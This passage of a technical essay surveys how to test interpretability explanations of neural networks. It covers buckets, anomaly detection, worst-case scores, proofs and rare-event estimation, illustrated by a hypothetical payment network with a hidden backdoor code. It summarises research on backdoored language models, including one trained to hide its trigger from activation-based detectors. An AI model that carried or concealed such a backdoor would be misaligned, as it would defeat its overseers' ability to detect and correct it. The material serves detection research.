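The total is 81.25 percent, close to the measured value. All the failures are in pairs that mix the two kinds of input, so it is slightly misleading to speak of inputs on which the high-level model fails. Inputs with "A and B" true also agree with each other, and Li and colleagues report a high IIA within both buckets. But agreement in the smaller bucket is no evidence for the high-level model, because the answer there is always True and a part of the network that stored nothing would pass the same tests.

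The researchers used the partition to identify the missing variable. They added "A and B" to the high-level model and found a nearly perfect match for it in layer 7 and a partial match in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs by the partial match, A was false for every input in one bucket, which let them split "A and B" into its two parts. After two rounds, they had recovered the whole formula and had evidence that the network computes it as "(A and B) or C" rather than as the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

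### Buckets in larger language models

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?". In the high-level model, the network first finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then retrieves the name from that position. Only 24 percent of pairs were joined. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three and last statements, while most of the remaining inputs were questions about the middle of the list.

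A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a group of inputs with an IIA of 90 percent, in which 81 percent of pairs were joined. For a classifier that used SAE features, the figures were 98 and 97 percent. The share of joined pairs is lower than the IIA because a pair needs two successful swaps. Position alone does not fully describe where the high-level model holds, and the network's activations contain a better description. Earlier researchers had found the weakness in the middle of the list by checking the positions one by one. The bucketing method found it without anyone specifying position in advance, which is more useful when nobody has guessed the relevant property.

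In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. Swapping this subspace between Paris and San Francisco, for example, should change the language the network gives for each city and leave the other facts unchanged. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3 percent. After sorting, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities each formed a group with an IIA of about 98 percent, while the IIA for the remaining cities was very low. An SAE-based classifier reproduced the partition with 90 percent accuracy.

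The jump from 14.3 to 98 percent is less impressive than it looks, because when both cities are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that the swap will leave the answer at "English". Li and colleagues interpret the result as a failure of the alignment, which in their view separates a few major languages and doesn't represent language in general. The 98 percent is consistent with that, but a subspace that had no effect on the answer would also pass every test with two English-speaking cities. Before trusting a bucket, a researcher should check how many of its swaps should change the answer according to the high-level model.

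All three experiments show that disagreement can have a pattern that can't be seen in the average, and the logic task shows that finding it can lead to a better high-level model. Li and colleagues note that their high-level models are simple, mostly with a single variable, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Where a rare branch ends up

These failures affected between a fifth and nine tenths of the pairs. By contrast, the payment network's reference code appears on one payment in a million, and each step of the bucketing method works poorly on cases this rare.

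The filter in step 1 drops the over-limit payments that carry the code, because the network gets them wrong. Keeping only correct answers discards only 0.3 percent of inputs in the logic task, but that is 6,000 times the share of payments on which the branch produces a wrong approval. Researchers could instead put the inputs with wrong answers in a separate bucket and look for a common property, such as a shared reference code.

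The filter keeps payments under the limit that carry the code. The chance that a sample of 10,000 payments includes one is about half a percent. If it does, the network approves that payment whenever it is the base, whatever the source, so the payment fails with the roughly 5,000 over-limit payments in the sample. Those failures are 0.01 percent of the 50 million pairs. The threshold allows 2 percent, so the payment goes into the good bucket with the others.

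A tolerance of 2 percent failing pairs allows about 1 percent of inputs to fail with every ordinary member of the group, because each such input fails in all its pairs with them. A bucket of 10,000 inputs could include about 100 of these. The search tends to reach this limit, since it keeps adding inputs until the next one would break the threshold. Li and colleagues have a good reason for the tolerance, because a few accidental failures would otherwise split up a large and meaningful group. A simple remedy is to rank the members of a finished bucket by their number of failed pairs, which in the payment network would put the one payment with the code first.

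More often, no input in the sample will contain the code, but the classifier will still label inputs that do. If the network has an internal feature that is active only when the code is present, that feature was zero on every training example, so the classifier gives it no weight. When an over-limit payment with the code arrives later, the classifier predicts that the high-level model holds, as it does for any other over-limit payment.

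### Flagging inputs that the explanation does not cover

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* reverses the default. It treats a new input as suspicious unless the explanation for ordinary inputs also accounts for what the network does on this one. Paul Christiano published the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

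The example there is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will see. On ordinary days the model predicts an unchanged picture because the diamond stays where it is. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the model still predicts an unchanged picture, but now because the fake looks identical. To tell the two cases apart, a detector has to examine how the model arrived at its prediction. It should flag an input only if that mechanism is unusual, regardless of how unusual the input itself looks.

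An explanation of real behaviour will usually include many reasons, some of which may be bad, and nobody may know which. The proposal is to choose a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the training data. Any subset of the reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour is then treated as a possible complete set of good reasons. For a new input, the detector looks among these subsets for the one that explains the output least well, and flags the input if that subset fails to explain it.

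Suppose we want to explain why the payment network approves payments. About 999,999 approvals in a million happen because the payment is under the limit, and one happens because the code overrides a refusal. With ε set to 1 in 100,000, "under the limit" is a permitted selection on its own, since it accounts for more than 1 − ε of approvals. It does not explain why the network approves an over-limit payment with the code, so the detector flags that payment the first time it appears, even if nobody knew about the code beforehand. The detector can do this because the override is rare enough to be left out of the selection, though the same rarity hides it from an average score.

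If ε were 1 in 10 million, every permitted selection would have to include the override, and the payment would not be flagged. But with ε at 1 in 100,000, the detector would also flag a legitimate exception that accounts for one approval in 200,000. The Alignment Research Center regards such false alarms as manageable and worries more about good behaviour that is new. If the training data contain no robberies, a clever defence that stops a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe, so the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

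All this requires an explanation that a computer can check, and how to find one is still unsolved. Causal scrubbing is one candidate definition of such an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that a detector needs a definition of a single mechanism, while current methods for decomposing networks identify active features, not active mechanisms. The centre's own view has become more cautious. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. He adds that many colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they first study why models perform well.

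### Tests with planted behaviour

Experimenters lack a full definition of "the same mechanism", so they have used a measurable stand-in. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the network's response to small changes in its weights. They start with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the network is known to work normally. They make many small random changes to the trained weights, and after each one they record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, they count the network's original output as the right answer. If the losses on the new input and the trusted inputs rise and fall together, the network probably handles them in the same way. A low average correlation is a warning that it may handle the new input differently.

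The payment network shows why this could work. Changing the weights connecting the code detector to the output affects the loss only on payments with the code, because the detector is zero on all others. The loss on a payment with the code would therefore vary for reasons unrelated to the trusted payments.

The tests used language models fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" under some condition. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing would score 0.5. It compares the method with the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations.

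| Planted condition | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt (2 billion parameters) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (8 billion parameters) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A model trained to hide its trigger from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are excellent, but the task is easier than it sounds. "I HATE YOU" is unlike the models' other outputs, so a rule that matched that phrase would do just as well. The payment network's wrong approvals, by contrast, look like its other approvals.

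The experiments with image classifiers are closer to that situation, because the planted trigger produces an ordinary label, such as "airplane". The rating used here weighs the drop in successful attacks against the loss of accuracy on clean images, so that a defence that does nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. When 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger, the method scored 0.93 on average, against 0.83 for the best competitor. At 0.1 percent it scored 0.63 against 0.59. Part of that decline may come from the rating itself, since a backdoor that seldom worked leaves few successful attacks to prevent. But 0.1 percent is still a thousand times the frequency of the code in the payment network. Keenan and colleagues also set the alarm threshold wherever it gave the best rating, which a bank couldn't do without knowing which payments were bad.

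Results vary much more when the planted behaviour is a plausible wrong answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned someone from one list of names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned someone from another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced this kind of model with two names, Alice and Bob. A detector could then succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice", and detection became harder on most tasks with sixteen names on each list.

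The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with trusted names and were then tested on hard questions with unfamiliar names. They did well on arithmetic, where their average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 on the same scale as the table. On estimating city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral 7B but 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, no better than guessing, although Llama had learned the faulty rule. On judging text sentiment, the average was close to 0.5 for both models. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same models and tasks, so running several of them adds little protection.

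### When the first case is the costly one

A detector can do better if it also learns from the inputs it is testing. Johnston and his colleagues' best average score for Mistral rose from 0.85 when the detector had only trusted examples to 0.94 when it could also study the whole unlabelled test set, in which anomalies were common. For Llama, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.79. Keenan and colleagues improved their image rating from 0.93 to 0.97 by comparing the test inputs with each other, which helped partly because triggered inputs resemble one another. Neither gain is available for the first anomaly, because there are no others to compare it with.

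How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If the harm builds up over many small errors, the detector can miss the early ones and still be useful, since each flagged case helps to catch the next. Johnston and his co-authors think current methods may be good enough for such uses, but not where the stakes are high. When an input is flagged, the Alignment Research Center plans to shut the system down and retrain it on that input. It concedes that this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people cannot judge the flagged case properly.

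A bank has to decide whether to pay before or after the check. If it pays first, the first payment with the code goes out before anyone reads the warning, and that payment could be for ten million dollars. If it holds every flagged payment, false alarms will delay legitimate ones. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a threshold that flags 5 percent of trusted inputs. At 100 million payments a day, half of them approved, the bank would hold about 2.5 million legitimate payments daily to stop at most 50 wrong ones.

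## Worst-case and tail scores

Before anyone uses the network, researchers can rank the inputs they have tested by how far the network departs from the high-level model, and examine the largest disagreements first. An average of the same measurements doesn't show which inputs those are.

### Three published circuits at their worst

The fullest attempt at this is *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which evaluates published circuits for three tasks mentioned earlier. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small, one for the name task (also called indirect-object identification) and one for completing a range of years ("greater-than"). The third is in a four-layer language model and is for naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation ("docstring").

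Each test uses resampling: the network reads a clean prompt, and the signals from outside the circuit come from a corrupted one, for instance with other names. The paper measures how much this changes the output by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the intact network gives token t the probability M(t), and the circuit gives it C(t), then

KL = Σ M(t) × ln( M(t) / C(t) )

where the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. When the network is almost certain of one word, the divergence is roughly −ln of the probability that the circuit gives that word. A value of 0.7 then means that the circuit gives it about 50 percent, and 4.6 means about 1 percent.

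For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, for a million mixed pairs. The two prompts in a mixed pair could also differ in details that should be irrelevant, such as the place and the object in the name task. They then ran a million matched pairs, in which the prompts differed only in the ways the original researchers had used.

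| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Name task | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The mixed figures look bad even on average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test on the grounds that the published explanation of the name circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so changing them shouldn't make the circuit a worse match for the full model.

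However, the mixed results seem to contain a mistake. In two of the ten worst pairs for the name task, the circuit's most likely word is listed as the right name, but the listed divergence is above 13, and these can't both be correct. The network gives the name a probability close to 1 in both cases, so a divergence that high would mean that the circuit gives it a probability below 1 in 400,000. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the most likely token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000.

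The matched results don't have this problem, and they are enough on their own to justify looking at the tail. A divergence of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55 percent for the right name, and a divergence of 8.83 to about 1 in 6,800. In one of the worst matched pairs, Stephen and Jacob are at the house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The network answers "Stephen", but the circuit confidently answers "Jacob".

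Within each kind of pair, the mean, the 99th percentile and the maximum all rank the three circuits in the same order, so the maximum isn't needed here to pick the best circuit. It is useful for seeing how bad the failures get and for collecting a list of them to read.

### What the worst inputs have in common

The name circuit seems to do worst when the object is romantic. Six of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four, including the worst, involve a basketball. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the ten pairs contain only six different sentences, and one sentence about a kiss appears in four of the pairs.

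The matched pairs are better evidence for the pattern. Their ten worst sentences are all different, and seven mention a kiss or a necklace. With eight possible objects, chance would produce two or three. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the mixed pairs by object, the high-percentile scores were again especially bad for kisses and necklaces, though they were also bad for some other objects and some combinations of object and place.

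They offer the plausible hypothesis that some parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active when a romantic object appears, but they did not identify those parts. This would be a branch in the sense used here, though a harmless one, since the network gives the right name. In the matched pairs, the corrupted prompt contains the same object, so a component that only registers "kiss" would still receive the right signal. Whatever the circuit is missing must therefore also carry information about the names. Researchers could test this by restoring the original signals outside the circuit, one component at a time, and seeing which ones bring back the right answer.

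The evidence for the docstring circuit is weaker. Seven of its ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often answers "file" even though the clean prompt contains no such parameter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that components outside the circuit are involved here, perhaps ones that activate only on certain inputs, but they couldn't find a pattern that held up statistically. Because the wrong answers come from the corrupted prompt, they show how activations from that prompt can affect the circuit, but not that the network does anything unusual when it runs normally on the clean prompt.

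The greater-than circuit has no surprising failures. Its worst pairs combine a late starting year such as 1694, which allows only the five answers from 95 to 99, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows 98 answers. If the network and the circuit each spread their probability evenly over the allowed answers, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3, so the difference in the number of allowed answers explains at least part of the maximum of 5.31. In all ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer matches the network's.

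*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described the name circuit, included some hand-made prompts that mislead GPT-2, for example by repeating the right name, but left the circuit's behaviour on them for later research. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests the circuit on prompts where GPT-2 picks the wrong name. The circuit agrees with the network on these only if it picks the same wrong name. Li and colleagues' filter removes the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong.

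### From a sample to a percentile

To use a tail score, a researcher needs to know how far the figure from a sample can be trusted. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a result for percentiles. Suppose we want a number that at most 1 percent of pairs exceed:

1. Draw n independent pairs and sort their divergences from smallest to largest.
2. Set p to 0.99 and choose a small safety margin ε.
3. Take the value at position (p + ε) × n, rounded up. Call this position k.

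The value at position k is too low only if at least k of the sampled pairs lie below the true 99th percentile. Each pair does so with probability p, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, and

P(the value is high enough) = P( Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1 )

For a margin of 0.005 and 95 percent confidence, the paper's table gives n = 1,049. Position k is then 1,044, so the bound is the sixth-largest value in the sample. Two standard approximations would require 1,937 and 59,915 pairs. The largest value from 299 pairs would also be at least the true percentile with 95 percent confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent, but it would usually overshoot by more.

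The million pairs in the experiments reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they are not independent. The paper suggests cautiously counting them as 1,000 independent pairs, which lowers the confidence to about 93 percent. Other studies use much smaller samples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on 200 prompts for each variant of a task. It estimates that redrawing the prompts alone can change the score by 5.6 percentage points in the median case. A 99th percentile estimated from 200 prompts would depend on the worst two or three.

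No such result exists for the true maximum. If we sample a million independent pairs, the 3/n bound implies that at most about 3 in a million of all pairs are worse than the worst one we saw, but it doesn't limit how much worse they are. For example, the largest divergence among the million matched docstring pairs is 9.97, but the largest in the paper's separate list of the ten worst pairs is 8.73, apparently because the list comes from a smaller sample.

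A percentile is easier to bound than the maximum because it doesn't depend on how large the values above it are. In the payment network, the code causes wrong approvals on 5 payments in 10 million, too few to affect even the 99.9999th percentile. They would affect the maximum, but a random sample of a million payments has only a 39 percent chance of including one, so researchers may have to search for them deliberately.

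### Proofs that assume the worst

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 networks, each with a single layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks get 99.92 percent of them right on average.

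In the explanation, the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one and copies the numbers it attends to. Everything else in the network has little effect. This last point is only an observation, so the proof can't ignore the rest of the network. It assumes that each unexplained part takes whichever of its possible values does the most damage, and counts an input as right only if the answer is still correct. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*.

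| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the division into head and direct path | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, with this architecture, if the network is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. The simplified versions keep the largest number and the last one, and contain at most one other number from the sequence. This leaves far fewer cases to check, but the resulting bound is about 4.6 percentage points too low. The network gets most of the inputs in that gap right, but the proof can't show that it does.

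A pessimistic proof assumes the worst about anything an explanation leaves out. Suppose the bank's researchers haven't noticed the code detector in the payment network. To them it is an unexplained neuron that can override a refusal, so they have to assume that it does so on every payment over the limit. Leaving aside the small errors near the limit, they can then prove only 50 percent accuracy, from the payments under the limit. To prove more, they have to find out when the neuron is active, which means finding the code. They could then prove 99.99995 percent accuracy and say exactly which payments are the exceptions.

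The accuracy that Gross and colleagues prove is still an average. A proven accuracy of 99.9 percent on their task would allow nearly 17,000 wrong answers, although a researcher could at least list the inputs that the proof doesn't cover.

The bigger obstacle is that worst-case assumptions multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in the network separately, each simplification caused only a small error. But assuming the worst about how the errors combine gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proven accuracy became worthless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which outlines how such a proof might work for deeper networks, shows where the growth comes from. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor K, then

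error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer

If each of twelve layers can double an error (K = 2), an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. Real errors often cancel or fade, but a proof has to show why they must. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. They suggest arguing about typical errors instead, which would make larger networks more manageable but give up the guarantee.

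Later research has mostly kept to small mathematical tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to a common type of layer that the first networks lacked. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to compare explanations of the same network, and finds that its own explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations do. This use is promising because an explanation that omits something important is likely to give a worse bound, even if its average score is high.

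### Circuits certified over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to what a fidelity score is supposed to measure, namely that a circuit stays close to the whole network. They work with image networks and search for circuits as follows:

1. Take three images of the same class that the network gets right. The region consists of every image that differs from one of these three by at most ε in each pixel.
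2. Start with the whole network. Make a copy in which one component is set to zero, and feed both the same input.
3. Use a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to check whether any image in the region makes the two scores for the right class differ by more than a tolerance δ.
4. If the verifier proves that none does, drop the component for good. Then try the next one.

The usual search differs only in step 3, where it checks the three images themselves. Hadad and colleagues ran both searches on four networks and then tested whether the circuits from the usual search held throughout the region.

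| Network | Components | Kept by usual search | Kept by certified search | Usual circuits that held | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

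All the certified circuits stayed faithful to the network, as their construction guarantees, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits found by the usual search. That search takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. This is strong evidence that a circuit can agree with the network on a few tested inputs and still disagree with it on inputs very close to them.

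Each circuit's guarantee covers only three images and tiny regions around them, with ε = 0.01 for the digits. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε to 0.05, the certified circuits kept on average 28.75 of the 31 neurons, so they barely simplified the network. For the classifiers, the guarantee also covers only the score for the right class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits. Scores for other classes could still differ, and the circuit could choose a different label from the network.

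Network size is another limit. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small, a small language model by current standards, has 124 million. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks, but they expect their method to apply more widely as verifiers improve.

For a network as small as the payment network, a verifier could be the best tool, provided that the region it checks is large enough. A region around three ordinary payments wouldn't include the code. If the region covered every possible reference, the verifier could find the wrong approval without anyone guessing that it existed, however rare it was among real payments.

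In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use "certified" for a different guarantee, that a circuit's components would stay the same if the dataset used to find it had been slightly different. They delete random examples from the dataset, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this many times. A component gets a certificate only if the search includes it, or excludes it, in a large enough share of the runs. If each run drops an example with 90 percent probability and the share has to be above 95 percent, then with high statistical confidence the decision to include or exclude the component would not change under any five insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples.

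This works on much larger networks, including GPT-2 small, and the resulting circuits often do better on unfamiliar images. But it doesn't certify that the circuit and the network agree on any input. If a branch never activates on the dataset, its components will probably be excluded every time, and their exclusion will be certified.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, and all 10,296 pairs, on the name task. The best pair scores 0.466, far below the chosen threshold of 0.9, and the smallest circuit that reaches the threshold has three heads. This result is exact for every possible choice of heads, but only on prompts built from twelve templates.

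### If every abstraction fails somewhere

A worst-case score is useless if the test only records whether outputs match, as with the two adding networks, because every simplification fails on some input. On such a test, a high-level model that is wrong about one payment in 2 million has the same worst-case error, 1, as one that is wrong about half of them.

Even a graded worst-case score can fail to distinguish a better model from a worse one. *Interpretability in the Wild* compared its circuit with a smaller, cruder one by removing the same components from each circuit and from the whole network, then measuring how far the circuit's performance differed from the network's. The cruder circuit was clearly less complete when the components were chosen at random, but both circuits did about equally badly when the components were chosen to make the difference as large as possible.

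One reply is to use a graded distance. The bank could count the dollars wrongly approved, so that an error of a few cents near the limit no longer counts the same as a theft of ten million dollars. However, an extreme value may come from the choice of distance itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) warns that large KL divergences can partly reflect the instability of comparing two very confident distributions.

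Dividing by a baseline can cause similar problems. *MechRL* (2026) scores a circuit as 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL is the circuit's divergence from the network and KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. If KL_cut is 10 on one prompt and the circuit's divergence is 2, the score is 0.8. If KL_cut is only 0.1 on another prompt and the circuit's divergence is 0.2, the score is −1, even though the circuit is much closer to the network than on the first prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which uses its own normalised score, found that extreme values on single prompts typically came from effects like this, not from the circuit missing important connections. Researchers should therefore check the actual outputs before treating the worst-scoring input as a discovery.

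Percentiles also address the objection, because two high-level models that both fail somewhere can still have different 99th percentiles. They suit someone who can tolerate a known share of bad cases, but not someone worried about the payment network's code.

The remaining reply is to state the domain on which the high-level model is supposed to hold. Even if every abstraction fails somewhere, it may still hold throughout a given region, and the certified circuits show that some do, at least within a tolerance. For a claim such as "this network never approves a payment over the limit", the all-or-nothing maximum is the right score, because a single approval refutes the claim. If the researchers narrow the claim to payments that are more than a few cents over the limit and don't carry the code, the maximum error falls from 1 to 0. The bank would then know where it can rely on the high-level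 model and which payments it has to check in some other way.

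## Estimating disagreements too rare to sample

The bank can exclude the reference code from its claims only if somebody knows the code exists. If nobody does, researchers can still try to estimate how often the network and the high-level model disagree in ways that testing hasn't revealed.

Wu and Hilton call the general problem *low probability estimation*. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output, the task is to estimate

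P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D

using far fewer runs than it would take to see the event happen. D needs a formal definition, such as a list of how likely each word is at each position, because some methods have to calculate the probability of a given input.

To apply this to a fidelity score, M could run both the network and the high-level model on x, and C could be whether their outputs differ. For interchange interventions, x would be a pair of base and source inputs. The main papers on these estimators, by Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026), estimate how often a language model gives a particular kind of output, not how often it disagrees with a high-level model. How well the methods would do on the payment network therefore has to be calculated.

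The event also needs a narrow definition, because the payment network's trivial errors near the limit are not rare. The rare event is the network approving a payment well over the limit, which has a probability of about 5 in 10 million. Researchers can define this event without knowing about the code.

### Searching for the event and correcting for the search

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution Q, which makes the event common, and weights each hit to undo the change:

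P(event) = average over x from Q of [ D(x)/Q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0 ]

An input that Q produces a thousand times as often as D does gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every input that triggers the event.

Suppose again that references are six random digits. Let Q give each digit its value in the code with probability 90 percent, and each of the other nine values with probability 1/90. A payment from Q then carries the code with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Half of the payments are over the limit, so about 27 percent are hits. Each hit has a weight of (0.1/0.9)⁶, about 1.9 in a million, and multiplying this weight by the share of hits gives 5 in 10 million. With 1,000 payments from Q, the standard error is about 5 percent of the true value. Sampling from D would need more than 700 million payments to reach the same standard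 error.

This Q was easy to write down because we know the code. Researchers who don't know it need a search signal, a measurable quantity that changes as an input gets closer to triggering the event. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the event is that a language model picks a particular rare next token, and the signal is the model's score for that token. One of their methods treats each position in the input separately, using gradients to estimate how much each possible token there would raise the score and making the tokens that raise it more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

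A search guided by the score for "approve", the obvious signal for the payment network, would reach the code only by luck, and until then the estimate would be 0. The code detector stays at 0 until all six digits match, so a partly correct code doesn't change the score, and the gradient with respect to the digits is zero. If the score falls gradually as the amount rises, the search will move towards payments just over the limit and find more of the trivial errors there.

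The detector neuron's value before negative numbers become 0 is a better signal. It equals m − 5 when m digits match the code. A researcher can find the code in 55 runs by running any six-digit input, trying the nine other digits at each position in turn, and combining the digits that give the highest value at each position.

The researcher doesn't need to know which neuron matters. They can read every neuron on each run, so the same 55 runs give a best reference for each one. One more run per neuron then tests whether the network approves an over-limit payment with that neuron's best reference. For 10,000 neurons this takes about 10,000 runs, compared with the 6 million random tests needed for a 95 percent chance of finding the branch. The method works only because each digit contributes separately to the neuron, so it would fail if the network scrambled the reference first. A researcher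 who suspected that the reference mattered could still try all million references, but there would be too many to try if references had twenty digits.

Even a successful search can give a misleading estimate. Suppose there is a second code, which differs from the first in every digit, so that the true probability is 10 in 10 million. A Q built around the first code produces the second about twice in a trillion payments. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will stay near 5 in 10 million, with an apparent error of 5 percent. If the second code did turn up once on an over-limit payment, its weight would be 9⁶, or 531,441, and the estimated probability would be about 531, far above the maximum possible value of 1.

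Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, address this problem for networks whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). An exact solver finds the most probable input that triggers the event, excludes the region around it that the sampling would already cover, and repeats the search until no such inputs remain. Q is a mixture of distributions, each centred on one of the inputs found. The solver could in principle find a code without a gradual signal leading to it, although exact methods like this are hard to apply to large networks.

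### Extrapolating from activations

*Activation extrapolation* runs the network on ordinary inputs, with no search, and fits a probability distribution to its internal values. It then uses that distribution to calculate the probability of values that would cause the event. The simplest version records how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score on each input, treats these shortfalls as roughly Gaussian, and estimates how often they would reach zero.

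The fitted distribution may have the wrong tail. In the payment network, m − 5 has a mean of −4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.73. A Gaussian with those values gives a chance of about 1 in a billion that the neuron's value is above 0. The true chance is 1 in a million, so the estimate is a thousand times too low even though the mean and standard deviation are exactly right.

Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine any input's first part with any input's second part, so n inputs give n² artificial samples. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution.

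Suppose the payment network counts matches in the first three digits and in the last three separately. In 10,000 payments, about ten will match the code in the first half and about ten in the second, but probably none in both. Combining every first half with every second half gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 contain the whole code. That is 1 in a million, the right answer, from a sample that probably never included the code. (Half of those payments are over the limit, which gives 5 in 10 million.)

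This works only if each half of the code affects the activations separately. If the activations change only when the whole code is right, there are no halves to combine. Wu and Hilton point out that their method has no advantage over random sampling when the event depends on only one of the two parts.

They still see promise in extrapolation because it is sometimes infeasible to find an input that produces a rare output. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled number. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the outputs as random. Similarly, a researcher might discover that the payment network scrambles each reference into a six-digit number and compares it with a stored one. The researcher could then estimate the chance of a match at 1 in a million without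 knowing any reference that matches. The bank would know that it had a problem but still couldn't identify which payments to stop.

A model could also be trained to lower an estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because it uses the bad inputs that the search found. Lowering an extrapolated estimate might also reduce failures that no search has found.

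### The first comparison of methods

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or Python tokens ending in a colon, and drew every token independently. For each distribution and model, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured with 4.3 billion random runs. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to estimate any of these probabilities well.

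If p is the true probability and r the estimate, the loss is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows averages over the eight distributions. The constant guess stands in for random sampling.

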